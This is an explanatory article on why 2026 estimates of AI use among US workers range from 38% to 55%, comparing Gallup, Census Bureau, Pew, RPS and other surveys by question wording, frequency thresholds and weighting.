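# How Gallup's finding that half of US workers use AI compares with other 2026 estimates of AI adoption

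## What did Gallup measure, and how far apart are the other estimates?

Polling organizations, the Census Bureau, a regional Federal Reserve bank and several groups of academics survey the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work in the United States, and their results differ widely. The polling company Gallup found in February 2026 that 50% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year. Other surveys of workers from the same year range from 38% to 55%. In surveys of businesses, about 18% to 20% use AI. Two estimates of the share of employment in businesses that use AI are 32% and 78%.

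Most of these figures can be true at once, because they come from different questions put to different respondents. The 32% and the 78% are harder to reconcile, since both are estimates of roughly the same quantity. The size of the spread matters to economists as well as survey specialists. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, treats the pace of adoption as important context for what economists most want to know about AI: how it will affect productivity and jobs, whether the massive investment in it can last, and which sectors it will disrupt.

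### Gallup's question and its seven answers

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees, randomly sampled from its standing panel, between February 4 and 19, 2026, with a margin of sampling error of ±0.9 percentage points. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a study of the same panel by an economist affiliated with Gallup, gives the question as "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role". Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI that covers any case of a computer doing, or enhancing, work that people normally do. They then choose one of seven answers, which run from "daily" through "a few times" a week, a month or a year, down to "once a year", "less often than once a year" and "never".

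*Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), a short report from the South African outlet The Common Sense, lists the same seven options for the first-quarter 2026 survey.

Three features of this question affect every comparison with other surveys. The words "in your role" exclude private use, so an employee who plans holidays with ChatGPT but never uses it for work should answer "never". The definition of AI is broad and not limited to chatbots. Gallup also asks about habitual use, without a reference period (a set stretch of time, such as the last week, that respondents are asked to recall). Someone who started using AI in January 2026 and now uses it every morning can truthfully answer "daily", and someone who uses it often but didn't in the week of the survey still counts as a user.

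Gallup uses the seven answers to count three groups of users, each a subset of the one before. Total users are employees who gave any of the top four answers, from "daily" down to "a few times a year". Frequent users gave one of the top two, and daily users gave the first. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, Gallup's report of the results, put total users at 50%, frequent users at 28% and daily users at 13% for February.

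These figures overlap, so they can't be added together, but subtracting them shows how often people use AI. If 28% use it at least a few times a week and 13% use it daily, then about 15% chose "a few times a week". Subtracting the 28% from the 50% who use AI at all leaves about 22% who chose "a few times a month" or "a few times a year". Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so each of these results could be off by a point. Of every 100 workers who use AI, then, about 26 use it daily, 30 use it a few times a week, and 44 use it less often.

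Makridis groups the answers the same way, under slightly different names, and gets similar results from the panel for the first quarter of 2026, with 27.4% frequent users and about 21% occasional users. The total is about 48%, slightly below Gallup's published 50%. Makridis includes only respondents aged 20 to 65, so an exact match would be surprising.

Gallup's scale has no "once a week" option. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on the poll, describes Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI weekly for mundane tasks. Someone with that habit has to choose between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month", and the choice determines whether Gallup counts them as a frequent user. The share of employees who use AI every week is therefore probably somewhat higher than the 28% Gallup counts as frequent users, though people often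 treat the two as the same.

### Where Gallup draws the line for a non-user

Gallup groups employees who answer "once a year" or "less often than once a year" with those who answer "never", and counts none of them as users. O'Brien and Sanders correctly write that about half of employees use AI only once a year or not at all. It would be a small error to say that half of employees never use AI.

In the previous quarter, the fourth of 2025, Gallup counted 46% of employees as total users. Kemp reported in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 49% said they "never" used AI in their role. The two rarest-use answers can therefore account for at most about 5% of employees (4% to 6%, allowing for rounding).

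If Gallup had counted everyone who ever uses AI at work, however rarely, its figure for that quarter would have been about 51% instead of 46%. If the group it left out was the same size in February 2026, including them would have raised the headline figure from 50% to about 55%. A stricter definition would change the figure much more. Counting only people who use AI at least a few times a week lowers it by 22 points, and counting only daily users lowers it by 37.

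### How the result changed in the retelling

Most of the confusion about the 50% figure comes from leaving out that it counts employees who use AI at work "at least a few times a year". Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* opens with "Half of Americans now use artificial intelligence at work". That sentence omits the frequency and replaces employees, the group Gallup surveyed, with all Americans, many of whom are retired, at school or otherwise not working. Axios gives the sample and the 13% daily figure further down, but a reader who stops at the first line could easily think that half of workers use AI every day, almost four times the share Gallup found.

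*AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, makes a subtler mistake with the middle figure. It lists 13% of employees as using AI daily and 28% as using it "a few times a week", as if these were separate groups. The 28% already includes the daily users, so adding the two figures to get 41% counts those users twice. The summary also reports that half of workers used AI at least a few times "last year", but the the survey question was about present habits, not a past calendar year.

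The figures have also changed since February. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, its running page of results, gives 53% total users, 32% frequent users and 16% daily users as of August 2026.

### What the other surveys count

In four other surveys from 2026, workers reported whether they used AI. In March, the Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS) included a question about whether workers had used AI for any of 11 job tasks, such as writing or searching for technical help. About 55% had used it for at least one, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

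Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports the lowest figure for workers. In its survey of February 17–23, almost the same days as Gallup's, 38% of employed adults said they ever use AI chatbots for tasks at work.

Two other estimates fall in between, both at about 45%. One comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey that economists run quarterly among adults aged 18 to 64. Its question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed respondents did in May 2026. The other estimate, from *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), is the share of workers who use AI for their work at least once a month. It is based on a Northeastern University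 survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026.

These surveys differ in how often a person must use AI to count as a user. Gallup counts people who use it at least a few times a year, and Northeastern counts those who use it at least once a month. The RPS question gives no frequency, so respondents decide what "use" means. The surveys also differ in what counts as AI. Gallup and the Census Bureau ask about all kinds of AI, while Pew asks only about chatbots. The RPS covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, as ChatGPT does.

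Even within one survey, estimated adoption can be much higher for AI in general than for one type of AI. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked business executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). Allen reports that, based on their answers, about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, but only about 54% worked at firms that used large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

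The SBU figures also describe employers rather than workers. A business can count as an AI user because one department runs one program, even if most of its staff never use it, and an employee can use a chatbot every day at a firm that has adopted nothing. Use by an employer is called organizational adoption, and it is easy to confuse with use by workers. Gallup confuses them on its own results page, where it first reports that 49% of *employees* say their organization has integrated AI, and a line later refers to 49% of *organizations*.

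In a separate survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, with 19.8% in the last reading.

That is a firm-weighted rate, which counts every business once, whatever its size. An employment-weighted rate weights each business by its number of employees, so it estimates the share of employment in businesses that use AI. For example, if an economy had nine shops with 10 employees each and one company with 910, and only the company used AI, the firm-weighted rate would be 10% (one of 10 businesses) and the employment-weighted rate would be 91% (910 of 1,000 employees). If only 50 of the company's employees used AI, the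 share of workers using it would be 5%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as "AI adoption".

Real data show the same effect in a milder form. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, draws on extra AI questions in the BTOS. It found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

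The table sets out the main estimates, with surveys of workers first and surveys of businesses after them.

| Survey | Reported by | Date | Who or what counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, HTOPS | U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks | 55% |
| Gallup | Kemp | February 2026 | Employees who use AI in their role a few times a year or more | 50% |
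| RPS | Nordqvist | May 2026 | Employed adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Northeastern University | Lazer and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Workers who use AI for work at least once a month | 45% |
| Pew | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Employed adults who use AI chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Census Bureau, BTOS | U.S. Census Bureau | Period ending May 3, 2026 | Businesses, firm-weighted | 19.8% |
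| Census Bureau, BTOS supplement | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses, firm-weighted | 18% |
| Census Bureau, BTOS supplement | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses, employment-weighted | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed, SBU | Allen | November 2025 | Businesses using any AI, employment-weighted | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed, SBU | Allen | November 2025 | Businesses using large language models, employment-weighted | 54% |

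The largest gap among the worker surveys is 17 percentage points, between the Census Bureau's 55% and Pew's 38%, from surveys about a month apart. The two employment-weighted rates for AI of any kind differ by 46 points, although they also date from around the same time. Estimates also varied widely in earlier surveys. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve review of 16 surveys, found estimates from about 5% to about 40% as of mid-2024.

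## How often must someone use AI to be counted as a user?

Each survey of workers has its own threshold for how often someone must use AI to count as a user. That alone can put two surveys 10 or 20 percentage points apart, even if their respondents use AI equally often. Several survey teams also published how often people use AI, so the same threshold can be applied to more than one survey, which shrinks most of the gaps.

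The highest of the headline figures, 55%, comes from the Census Bureau's household survey, HTOPS. The bureau also asked the people it counted as users about their AI use in the previous week.

### The Census Bureau's checklist

The U.S. Census Bureau conducted the survey on March 13–30, about a month after Gallup's (*March 2026 HTOPS Household Pulse*, 2026). In its request for federal approval of the survey, *Supporting Statement A*, the bureau planned to send letters to a new random sample of households, use an online questionnaire, and collect about 13,564 responses. The bureau labels the results experimental, meaning they may not meet all of its quality standards.

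The survey described AI as computer systems' ability to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and making decisions. Its examples, which the bureau also gives businesses in the BTOS, were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. These cover much more than chatbots, so a warehouse worker who takes orders through a voice-recognition headset could truthfully report using AI.

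The bureau then asked about 11 job tasks. The most common use of AI was searching for information or technical help (37% of workers), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each), interpreting, translating or summarizing information (31%), and administrative tasks (27%). Fewer workers had used AI for coding, customer support or logistics.

A checklist like this will usually identify more users than a single question. To answer "do you use AI in your role?", people have to search their memory, decide what qualifies as AI, and judge whether they use it enough to say yes. A list makes remembering much easier by naming specific tasks. An office manager who doesn't think of herself as an AI user may see "translate" on the list and remember that she once pasted a supplier's email into a chatbot.

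Since 55% of workers had used AI for at least one task and 37% had used it for searching, at least 18% of workers (a third of users) had used it only for something else. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a similar pattern when it asked about ten tasks. One in five workers said that AI had taken over work on at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor, but only 7.1% said this about the most common task.

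A general question would not necessarily have missed a third of the Census Bureau's users. The five most common tasks add up to 159%, or almost three tasks per user, and someone who uses AI for three tasks would probably answer yes to a general question too. A checklist is more likely to add people with one minor use.

Checklists can also overcount users, because some respondents tick boxes carelessly. The polling company Ipsos seems to have guarded against this in its questionnaire for Epoch AI by listing "Threlma AI", apparently an invented name, among the AI services, which would identify anyone who ticks everything. To measure how many percentage points a checklist adds, a survey would have to give half its respondents the list and the other half a single question. None of the surveys compared here reports such a test.

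It is also unclear how far back the Census Bureau's task question reached. The bureau's article on the results says that workers "have used" AI for these tasks and gives no reference period. An earlier edition of the survey had one. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the June 2025 edition asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and the answer was yes for 57% of respondents. (USAFacts opens by describing this as 57% of Americans having used AI, which isn't the same thing.)

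If the March 2026 question kept the two-month limit, the 55% leaves out many people who use AI only a few times a year. If it had no limit, the 55% includes people who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and never used one again. The question must have covered more than a week, since 30% of the users said they hadn't used AI in the last week.

### From 55% to daily and weekly use

The bureau's follow-up question makes the conversion possible. Its results are shares of *users*, so each has to be multiplied by 55% to give a share of all workers:

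- 24% of users used AI every day in the last week: 0.24 × 55% = 13.2% of workers.
- 46% used it on at least one day, but not every day: 0.46 × 55% = 25.3% of workers.
- 30% did not use it at all that week: 0.30 × 55% = 16.5% of workers.

The first two groups together make up 38.5% of workers. The bureau rounds its percentages, so the total could be anywhere from about 38% to 39%, and the comparisons below use 38%. The same answers could support a headline saying that "more than half of workers use AI", "almost four in ten" or "about one in eight".

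Gallup's figure for daily use in February was also 13%, although the two surveys' headline figures are five points apart. The match makes sense even though Gallup asked one general question and the Census Bureau used a checklist, because someone who uses AI every day doesn't need a list of tasks to remember it. The Census Bureau's wording, "every day in the last week", excludes a habitual user who missed one day, while Gallup lets people judge for themselves whether their use is daily. Any effect of this difference seems to be small.

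The figures for weekly use look much further apart, at 38% for the Census Bureau and 28% for Gallup, but they aren't directly comparable because Gallup's counts only people who use AI *a few times* a week or more. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes the 28% as "daily and weekly usage", and Gallup itself says its frequent users have built AI into their "weekly workflows".

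The Census Bureau's threshold is lower, since using AI on a single day is enough. The Bureau also asks about one particular week, whereas Gallup asks how often people usually use AI. Some people who use AI only a few times a month will have used it in the week before the survey, so the Census Bureau counts them, but they aren't included in Gallup's 28%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the 10-point gap this could explain. About 22% of Gallup's employees used AI either a few times a month or a few times a year. Gallup doesn't report the two groups separately, but in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a June poll with a similar scale, 10% of employed adults chose "a few times a month". The calculation therefore assumes that Gallup's 22% consists of 10% who use AI on about three days a month and 12% who use it about four times a year.

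Someone who uses AI on three days a month has roughly a 55% chance of using it in any given week if the days fall at random, and a 70% chance if they are evenly spaced. For someone who uses it four times a year, the chance is about 8%. Together, these two groups would add six to eight points to the share who used AI in the last week. If all the frequent users also used it that week, the total would be 34% to 36%. The checklist, the later date and random variation would then account for only the remaining two to four points.

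### The same gap in another survey

The RPS, the quarterly survey about generative AI, supports this reading. Allen reports that in November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it at least once in the last week, and 12% had used it daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gallup found 12% using AI daily that same autumn and roughly a quarter using it at least a few times a week. Daily use was therefore the same in both surveys, and the gap between "at least once last week" and "a few times a week or more" was again about 10 points.

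The gap persisted in the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the RPS figure for use in the last week at 39.2%, while Semafor (2026) reported that Gallup's share of frequent users was 30%. A difference of nine or ten points in three separate quarters, against two different surveys, is unlikely to be due to sampling error and mostly reflects differences in what respondents were asked.

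The RPS and the Census Bureau's survey differ by ten percentage points on the share who use AI at all, with the RPS at 45% in May 2026 and the Census Bureau at 55% in March. For use in the last week, the gap is only one point, with the RPS at 39% and the Census Bureau at 38%.

This is because few of the RPS's users use generative AI only occasionally. About 87% of them had used it in the last week, compared with 70% of the Census Bureau's users. The RPS question states no threshold, so respondents set their own, and many people who use generative AI only now and then apparently answer no.

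The Census Bureau and RPS figures for AI use in the last week nearly match, probably partly by luck. The Census Bureau defines AI more broadly, which should have made its figure higher, so something else may have lowered it.

### Six surveys in one table

Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University surveyed an opt-in sample of 20,275 workers (volunteers from online survey marketplaces) between June 21 and August 11, 2026. They found that 45% use AI for work at least monthly. Another 10% said they had tried it only once or twice, and the researchers did not count them as users. Including them would raise the share to 55%, the same as the Census Bureau's figure.

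In a June 2026 poll for Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, Ipsos asked 1,309 employed adults how much they use AI tools or applications at work. Of these, 8% said multiple times a day, 9% daily, 12% a few times a week, 10% a few times a month, 23% rarely and 36% never. Users therefore make up 17% of the sample if they must use AI at least daily, 29% if at least a few times a week, 39% if at least a few times a month, and 62% if any use counts.

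Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) rounds the 29% to "three in ten" and describes it as use "at least weekly". That description has the same flaw as calling Gallup's 28% weekly use, because neither survey had a separate answer option for people who use AI once a week.

NORC is a research organization that runs a survey panel called AmeriSpeak. The latest figures in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) are from November 7–9, 2025, when 23% used AI at work daily, 14% weekly and 18% occasionally, and 45% never did.

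| How often people use AI at work | HTOPS, March 2026 | Gallup, February 2026 | RPS, second quarter 2026 | Northeastern, summer 2026 | Ipsos, June 2026 | NORC, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, however rare | 55% | about 55% (estimate) | 45% | 55% | 62% | 55% |
| At least monthly | not published | between 28% and 50% | not published | 45% | 39% | not published |
| Weekly: at least once a week, or once in the last week | 38% | not published | 39% | not published | not published | 37% |
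| Weekly: a few times a week or more | not published | 28% | not published | not published | 29% | not published |
| Daily | 13% | 13% | 12% (November 2025) | not published | 17% | 23% |

Gallup's 55% in the first row is the earlier estimate that includes employees who use AI once a year or less.

**Any use.** Four of the six surveys report 55%, but NORC's and Northeastern's figures would probably not have matched if the surveys had run at the same time, because NORC's is more than half a year older and use grew in between. Ipsos's figure is high, which may be partly because it offered the answer "rarely". Respondents can choose that answer without counting how often they use AI, so it easily fits someone who used it once, two years ago.

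Gallup counted 52% of US workers as AI users in the second quarter of 2026. If another 5% or so used AI once a year or less, as in late 2025, then about 57% used it at all, which is still five points below Ipsos's estimate.

Northeastern's and Ipsos's estimates of monthly AI use are six points apart, and their thresholds differ slightly. Northeastern counts someone who uses AI once a month as a user, but in the Ipsos poll that person would have had to choose between "a few times a month" and "rarely". Northeastern's survey also ran later and used an opt-in sample. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

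**Weekly use.** The surveys agree closely on each of the two kinds of weekly use, with figures of 37% to 39% in one row and 28% to 29% in the other, although the figures come from different months. The best comparison is between Gallup and Ipsos in the second quarter of 2026, since both used random samples and similar scales. Gallup found that 30% used AI at least a few times a week and 15% used it daily, while Ipsos found 29% and 17%. Both differences are within the Ipsos poll's margin of error of 2.7 points for its full sample.

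NORC's estimate of daily use, 23%, is almost twice the 12% that both Gallup and the RPS found that autumn, and even a margin of error of four or five points wouldn't account for the difference. The answer options may partly explain it. If respondents chose from the same four groups that NORC reports, someone who uses AI three or four days a week had to pick either "daily" or "weekly", and some would have rounded up. That would also explain why NORC's combined figure for daily and weekly use, 37%, is so close to those of the other surveys.

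NORC's charts give the full sample size of 1,090 adults but don't show how many had jobs. Including people without jobs should lower the figures for use at work, so it can't explain a high figure. In any case, 37% of the over-60s reported using AI at work, which would be surprisingly high if every retired person in the sample had answered.

A Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 doesn't fit the table. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one in four workers in the survey had used generative AI on the job. A strict threshold could produce a figure that low, but counting only use in the past week would not be strict enough, since the RPS found 35% on that measure just a month later. Frequency doesn't explain Pew's 38% either, since Pew set no minimum.

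### How well do people remember rare use?

The surveys agree better on frequent use than on rare use, and memory is a likely reason. People can report a daily habit without recalling any particular occasion, but they have to remember separate events to choose between "a few times a year" and "once a year". Some of those events are months old and many are trivial, so people may forget one, or think that something from 18 months ago happened last spring. Recent adopters also have little basis for an answer, since someone who first tried AI in December and has used it twice since can't know yet whether that is a yearly habit or the start of a weekly one.

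In the Census Bureau's HTOPS, 16.5% of workers counted as users but hadn't used AI in the last week, compared with only about 6% in the RPS. The HTOPS checklist may remind people of rare uses that the RPS's general question doesn't bring to mind. But the gap would look the same if people answering the RPS remembered those uses and decided they were too minor to mention. The broader definition of AI in HTOPS may also account for some of the difference.

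A short reference period avoids most of these problems because people can usually remember last week. But only about a quarter of the people who use AI once a month will have used it in any given week, so a last-week figure misses the rest. It is therefore better for measuring how many workers are using AI at a given time than how many have ever used it.

Gallup's 50% is therefore less reliable than its 28% or 13%. On the split assumed above, about 12 of the 50 points come from people who use AI only a few times a year, and who are counted only if they remember a second or third occasion. Allen raises the related concern that AI tools are now so easy to reach that surveys can't easily separate experimental or incidental use from use that matters. A higher threshold excludes much of the incidental use, but also some use that is rare and important.

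### Different thresholds, different users

Raising the threshold from weekly to daily use also changes who counts as a user, making the gender gap much wider. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 71% of the men and 67% of the women who use AI at work had used it in the last week, but 30% of the men had used it every day, compared with 17% of the women.

By contrast, the education gap is already wide at a low threshold. Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern found that 30% of workers with a high school education used AI at least monthly, compared with 74% of those with graduate degrees. Groundwork Collaborative found a similar divide by type of job, with 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers using it at least monthly.

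Counting only workers who used AI in the last week widens the education gap. In the Census Bureau's survey, workers with a bachelor's degree were more likely to use AI, and 75% of those who did had used it in the last week, compared with 59% of users with a high school diploma or less.

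## Does it matter whether the question says AI, generative AI or chatbots?

Three surveys of American workers in February 2026 each asked about a different technology. Gallup asked about AI, and Kemp reported that 50% of employees used it. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), 43% of workers reported using generative AI. Pew Research Center asked about chatbots and found 38%. The figures fall as the term narrows from AI to generative AI to chatbots, as expected if the wording explains the differences.

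The wording probably explains some of the 12-point spread. It is hard to tell how much, because the surveys also differ in other ways, at least one of which could produce a gap of the same size.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The RPS has run since 2020. Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard added questions about generative AI in August 2024 and have repeated them every quarter. The survey company Qualtrics collects about 5,000 responses online each time. The RPS copies many questions from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly employment survey, so that the researchers can check their results against official figures (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*).

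Before the questions about use, respondents read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney (an image generator) as examples. The economists added the product names because they thought some people would know them better than the term "generative AI". Employed respondents then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

The RPS question is so short because its wording comes from a 1984 supplement to the Current Population Survey, which asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, adapted that wording so they could compare the spread of computers and generative AI. The computer question set no minimum frequency, so the RPS question doesn't either. People who answer yes then report how many days they used generative AI in the last week, for how long, and which products.

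In the first quarter of 2026, 43.4% answered yes, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The result doesn't seem to depend much on which company recruits the respondents. In December 2024, Bick and colleagues put the same questions to another company's online panel, and 27.1% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, compared with 26.5% in the RPS that autumn.

### Pew's question about chatbots

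Pew's 38% comes from two questions. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center first asked everyone, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" It then asked those who said yes, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and gave a list of purposes. Only chatbot users who were working for pay saw the item "For tasks at work".

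*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 1,894 people who saw the item said yes. Among all 3,038 working adults in the survey, Pew found that 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, 22% use them only for other things, and 40% don't use them at all. So 60% of working adults use chatbots, but reporting that figure as "AI use among workers" would overstate use at work by more than half.

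The first question can also screen out people who use generative AI at work. Someone whose office software summarizes her meetings may consider that a software feature rather than a chatbot. If she uses nothing else, she would answer no to the first question and never see the one about work.

| | Gallup | RPS | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology named | AI, broadly defined | Generative AI, with a definition and three examples | Chatbots, with three examples |
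| Words about work | "in your role" | "for your job" | "For tasks at work" |
| Answer choices | Seven frequencies | Yes or no | Yes or no, after a first question about any chatbot use |
| Ages | 18 and over | 18–64 | 18 and over |
| Share, February 2026 | 50% | 43% | 38% |

### Other differences that could produce the same order

The answer choices alone could explain the seven-point gap between Gallup and the RPS. Gallup's total includes people who use AI only a few times a year, about 12% of employees on the assumption used earlier. If a little over half of them would answer no to a yes-or-no question, Gallup's figure would fall to the RPS's even if its question still named the same technology.

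The figures for daily use in the autumn of 2025 support the same conclusion, since they were 12% in both surveys. If the word "AI" brought in many regular users of other kinds of AI, Gallup's figure should have been higher. So any effect of saying "AI" instead of "generative AI" is probably mostly among occasional users, whose answers also depend most on the choices a survey offers.

Age matters less. The RPS leaves out people over 64, who use AI less, so its figure should be slightly higher than if it covered all ages. This would narrow the gap with Gallup and widen the gap with Pew, but only slightly, because few workers are that old. If 7% of workers were 65 or older and a fifth of them used chatbots for work, leaving them out would raise Pew's 38% by a little over one point. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole five-point gap between Pew and the RPS, since samples of this size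 usually differ by less than three points by chance.

Surveys that ask about the same technology can also disagree widely. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption among US workers in the mid-to-high 30s, in percent, for the end of 2025. The RPS found 41% that November, and the Federal Reserve survey mentioned earlier found one in four workers using generative AI on the job in October. These estimates span about 16 points, more than the 12-point gap between Gallup and Pew.

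### What people think of as AI

It would hardly matter whether a survey said "AI" or "chatbots" if most people took "AI" to mean chatbots. In an open question, Pew's February survey asked adults for the first type of AI that comes to mind, before any of its AI questions had mentioned chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 29% named chatbots, either in general or by brand, which was by far the most common answer. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models, and 3% search engines.

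About three in ten people, then, may well think of the same thing when they hear "AI" and "chatbot". The others could still count ChatGPT as AI when answering a question about work, even if they think first of something else, such as the Terminator. Gallup's respondents also read a definition before they answer, which should make first associations less important.

The context of the question also affects what people picture. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, published in the newsletter Second Raven, describes an October 2025 survey of 500 US adults that asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An automated interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, while others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. A much larger share pictured generative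 AI than in Pew's survey, probably because the question was about products and services. A question about AI "in your role" may similarly lead people to think of tools they could use at a desk.

Pew's data allow a more direct comparison, because Pew asked the same 5,119 people about both AI and chatbots on almost the same scale. Asked how often they "interact with" AI, 51% said at least about once a day and 66% said at least several times a week. The figures for using chatbots were 24% and 34%. Differences in sample, date or age range can't explain these gaps.

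They still don't measure how answers change when a survey swaps "AI" for "chatbots" or the reverse. "Interact with" is looser than "use", because a person can interact with AI just by calling an automated phone line. Both questions also covered life in general, where people encounter AI in smart speakers and video recommendations as well as in chatbots. But people clearly recognize a lot of AI that they don't consider chatbots, so the two words aren't interchangeable.

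### Chatbot users in Gallup's own survey

Gallup's data also show what happens when the technology narrows within a single survey, this time for use at work. In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, reports that more than six in ten employees who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools, and 14% used coding assistants. The data-graphics site Voronoi gives the first figure as 61%. (It describes this as a share of "respondents", but 61% of all employees can't use chatbots at work if only 45% use any AI.)

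Multiplying the two figures (0.61 × 45%) gives about 27% of all employees. Counting only chatbot users would therefore have lowered Gallup's figure by about 18 points, even with the same respondents.

This supports the idea that the named technology matters, but the Gallup and Pew figures don't fit together easily. If 61% of AI users still used chatbots in February 2026, when Gallup's total had reached 50%, about 31% of employees would have been chatbot users. Pew found 38% that month. To match Pew's figure, the share of Gallup's AI users who use chatbots would have had to rise from 61% to 76% in six months, which is possible but would be a big change.

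Gallup's list of tools is a more likely explanation. The percentages Voronoi gives for the 12 types add up to 204%, or about two types per user, and the types overlap. An employee who uses ChatGPT only to polish emails could tick "writing and editing" and leave "chatbots" blank. Pew named ChatGPT in its question, so the same employee would almost certainly have said yes. The 27% therefore probably underestimates chatbot use, and the 18-point drop probably overstates the effect of the word.

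What Gallup's AI users do with the technology also suggests that most of them have generative AI in mind. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that their most common uses in the second quarter of 2026 were writing, research and problem-solving. A chatbot can help with all three, but few people would describe their use of a fraud-detection system or a warehouse robot in those terms.

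### AI that workers don't notice

Software companies have built AI into search engines, email, spreadsheets and specialized industry programs, so workers can use it without realizing it. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because respondents may not think of features such as automatic writing suggestions as generative AI.

Some people do count such features. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in the online appendix to the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that about 16% of adults in the August and November 2024 RPS surveys said they used generative AI inside existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot. But only people who had already said they used generative AI saw the list of products, so the figure excludes anyone who didn't realize they had used it.

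In a late 2024 survey, Gallup (2025) found that 36% of US adults said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99% reported using at least one of six common products that contain it. Those questions weren't about work, but Gallup's workplace definition of AI is broad enough that employees could also use AI without recognizing it. The definition arguably covers even spam filters, so if employees applied it literally, almost everyone with a work email account would count as a user. Gallup's 50% can therefore only be a count of people who use AI that they recognize as AI.

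Few workers who read an AI summary at the top of a search page seem to count it as using an AI tool for their job. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Yet Voronoi reports that just 10% of the AI users in Gallup's survey selected AI-powered search or research tools, which is less than 5% of all employees. The Pew and Gallup figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew's includes private searches and Gallup's category may sound like a specialized product.

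Workers don't always realize they are using AI, and this lowers the broad estimates more than the narrow ones. People nearly always know when they are typing to a chatbot, so Pew's figure should miss few chatbot users. A bank clerk whose software flags suspicious payments, or a driver whose route comes from a machine-learning program, could count as an AI user in Gallup's survey but may well answer "never". If workers recognized all the AI they use, Gallup's figure would rise much more than Pew's, and the gap would be far wider than 12 points.

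### What a randomized test would have to vary

None of the survey teams compared here has reported randomly assigning respondents to questions about AI, generative AI or chatbots, a test that would settle how much the wording matters. The closest is Bick and colleagues' August 2025 experiment on question order.

Until then, the RPS first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who had whether they used it. In the experiment, one random group got this original version. The other group got the question about use straight away, and people who said no could then give "haven't heard of it" as their reason. In the first group, 79.6% had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. The share of users among those who had heard of it was about the same in both groups, so the overall share of users was higher in the second. The economists suspect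 some people denied having heard of generative AI because they guessed this would spare them further questions.

They then adjusted their 2024 results to correct for this, which raised reported use by five or six points. Their original figure for August and November 2024, 26.5% of workers, rose to about 32%, the average of the two quarterly figures that FRED now gives. The correction was about as large as the gap between the RPS and Pew, and almost as large as the gap between the RPS and Gallup, even though the name of the technology hadn't changed.

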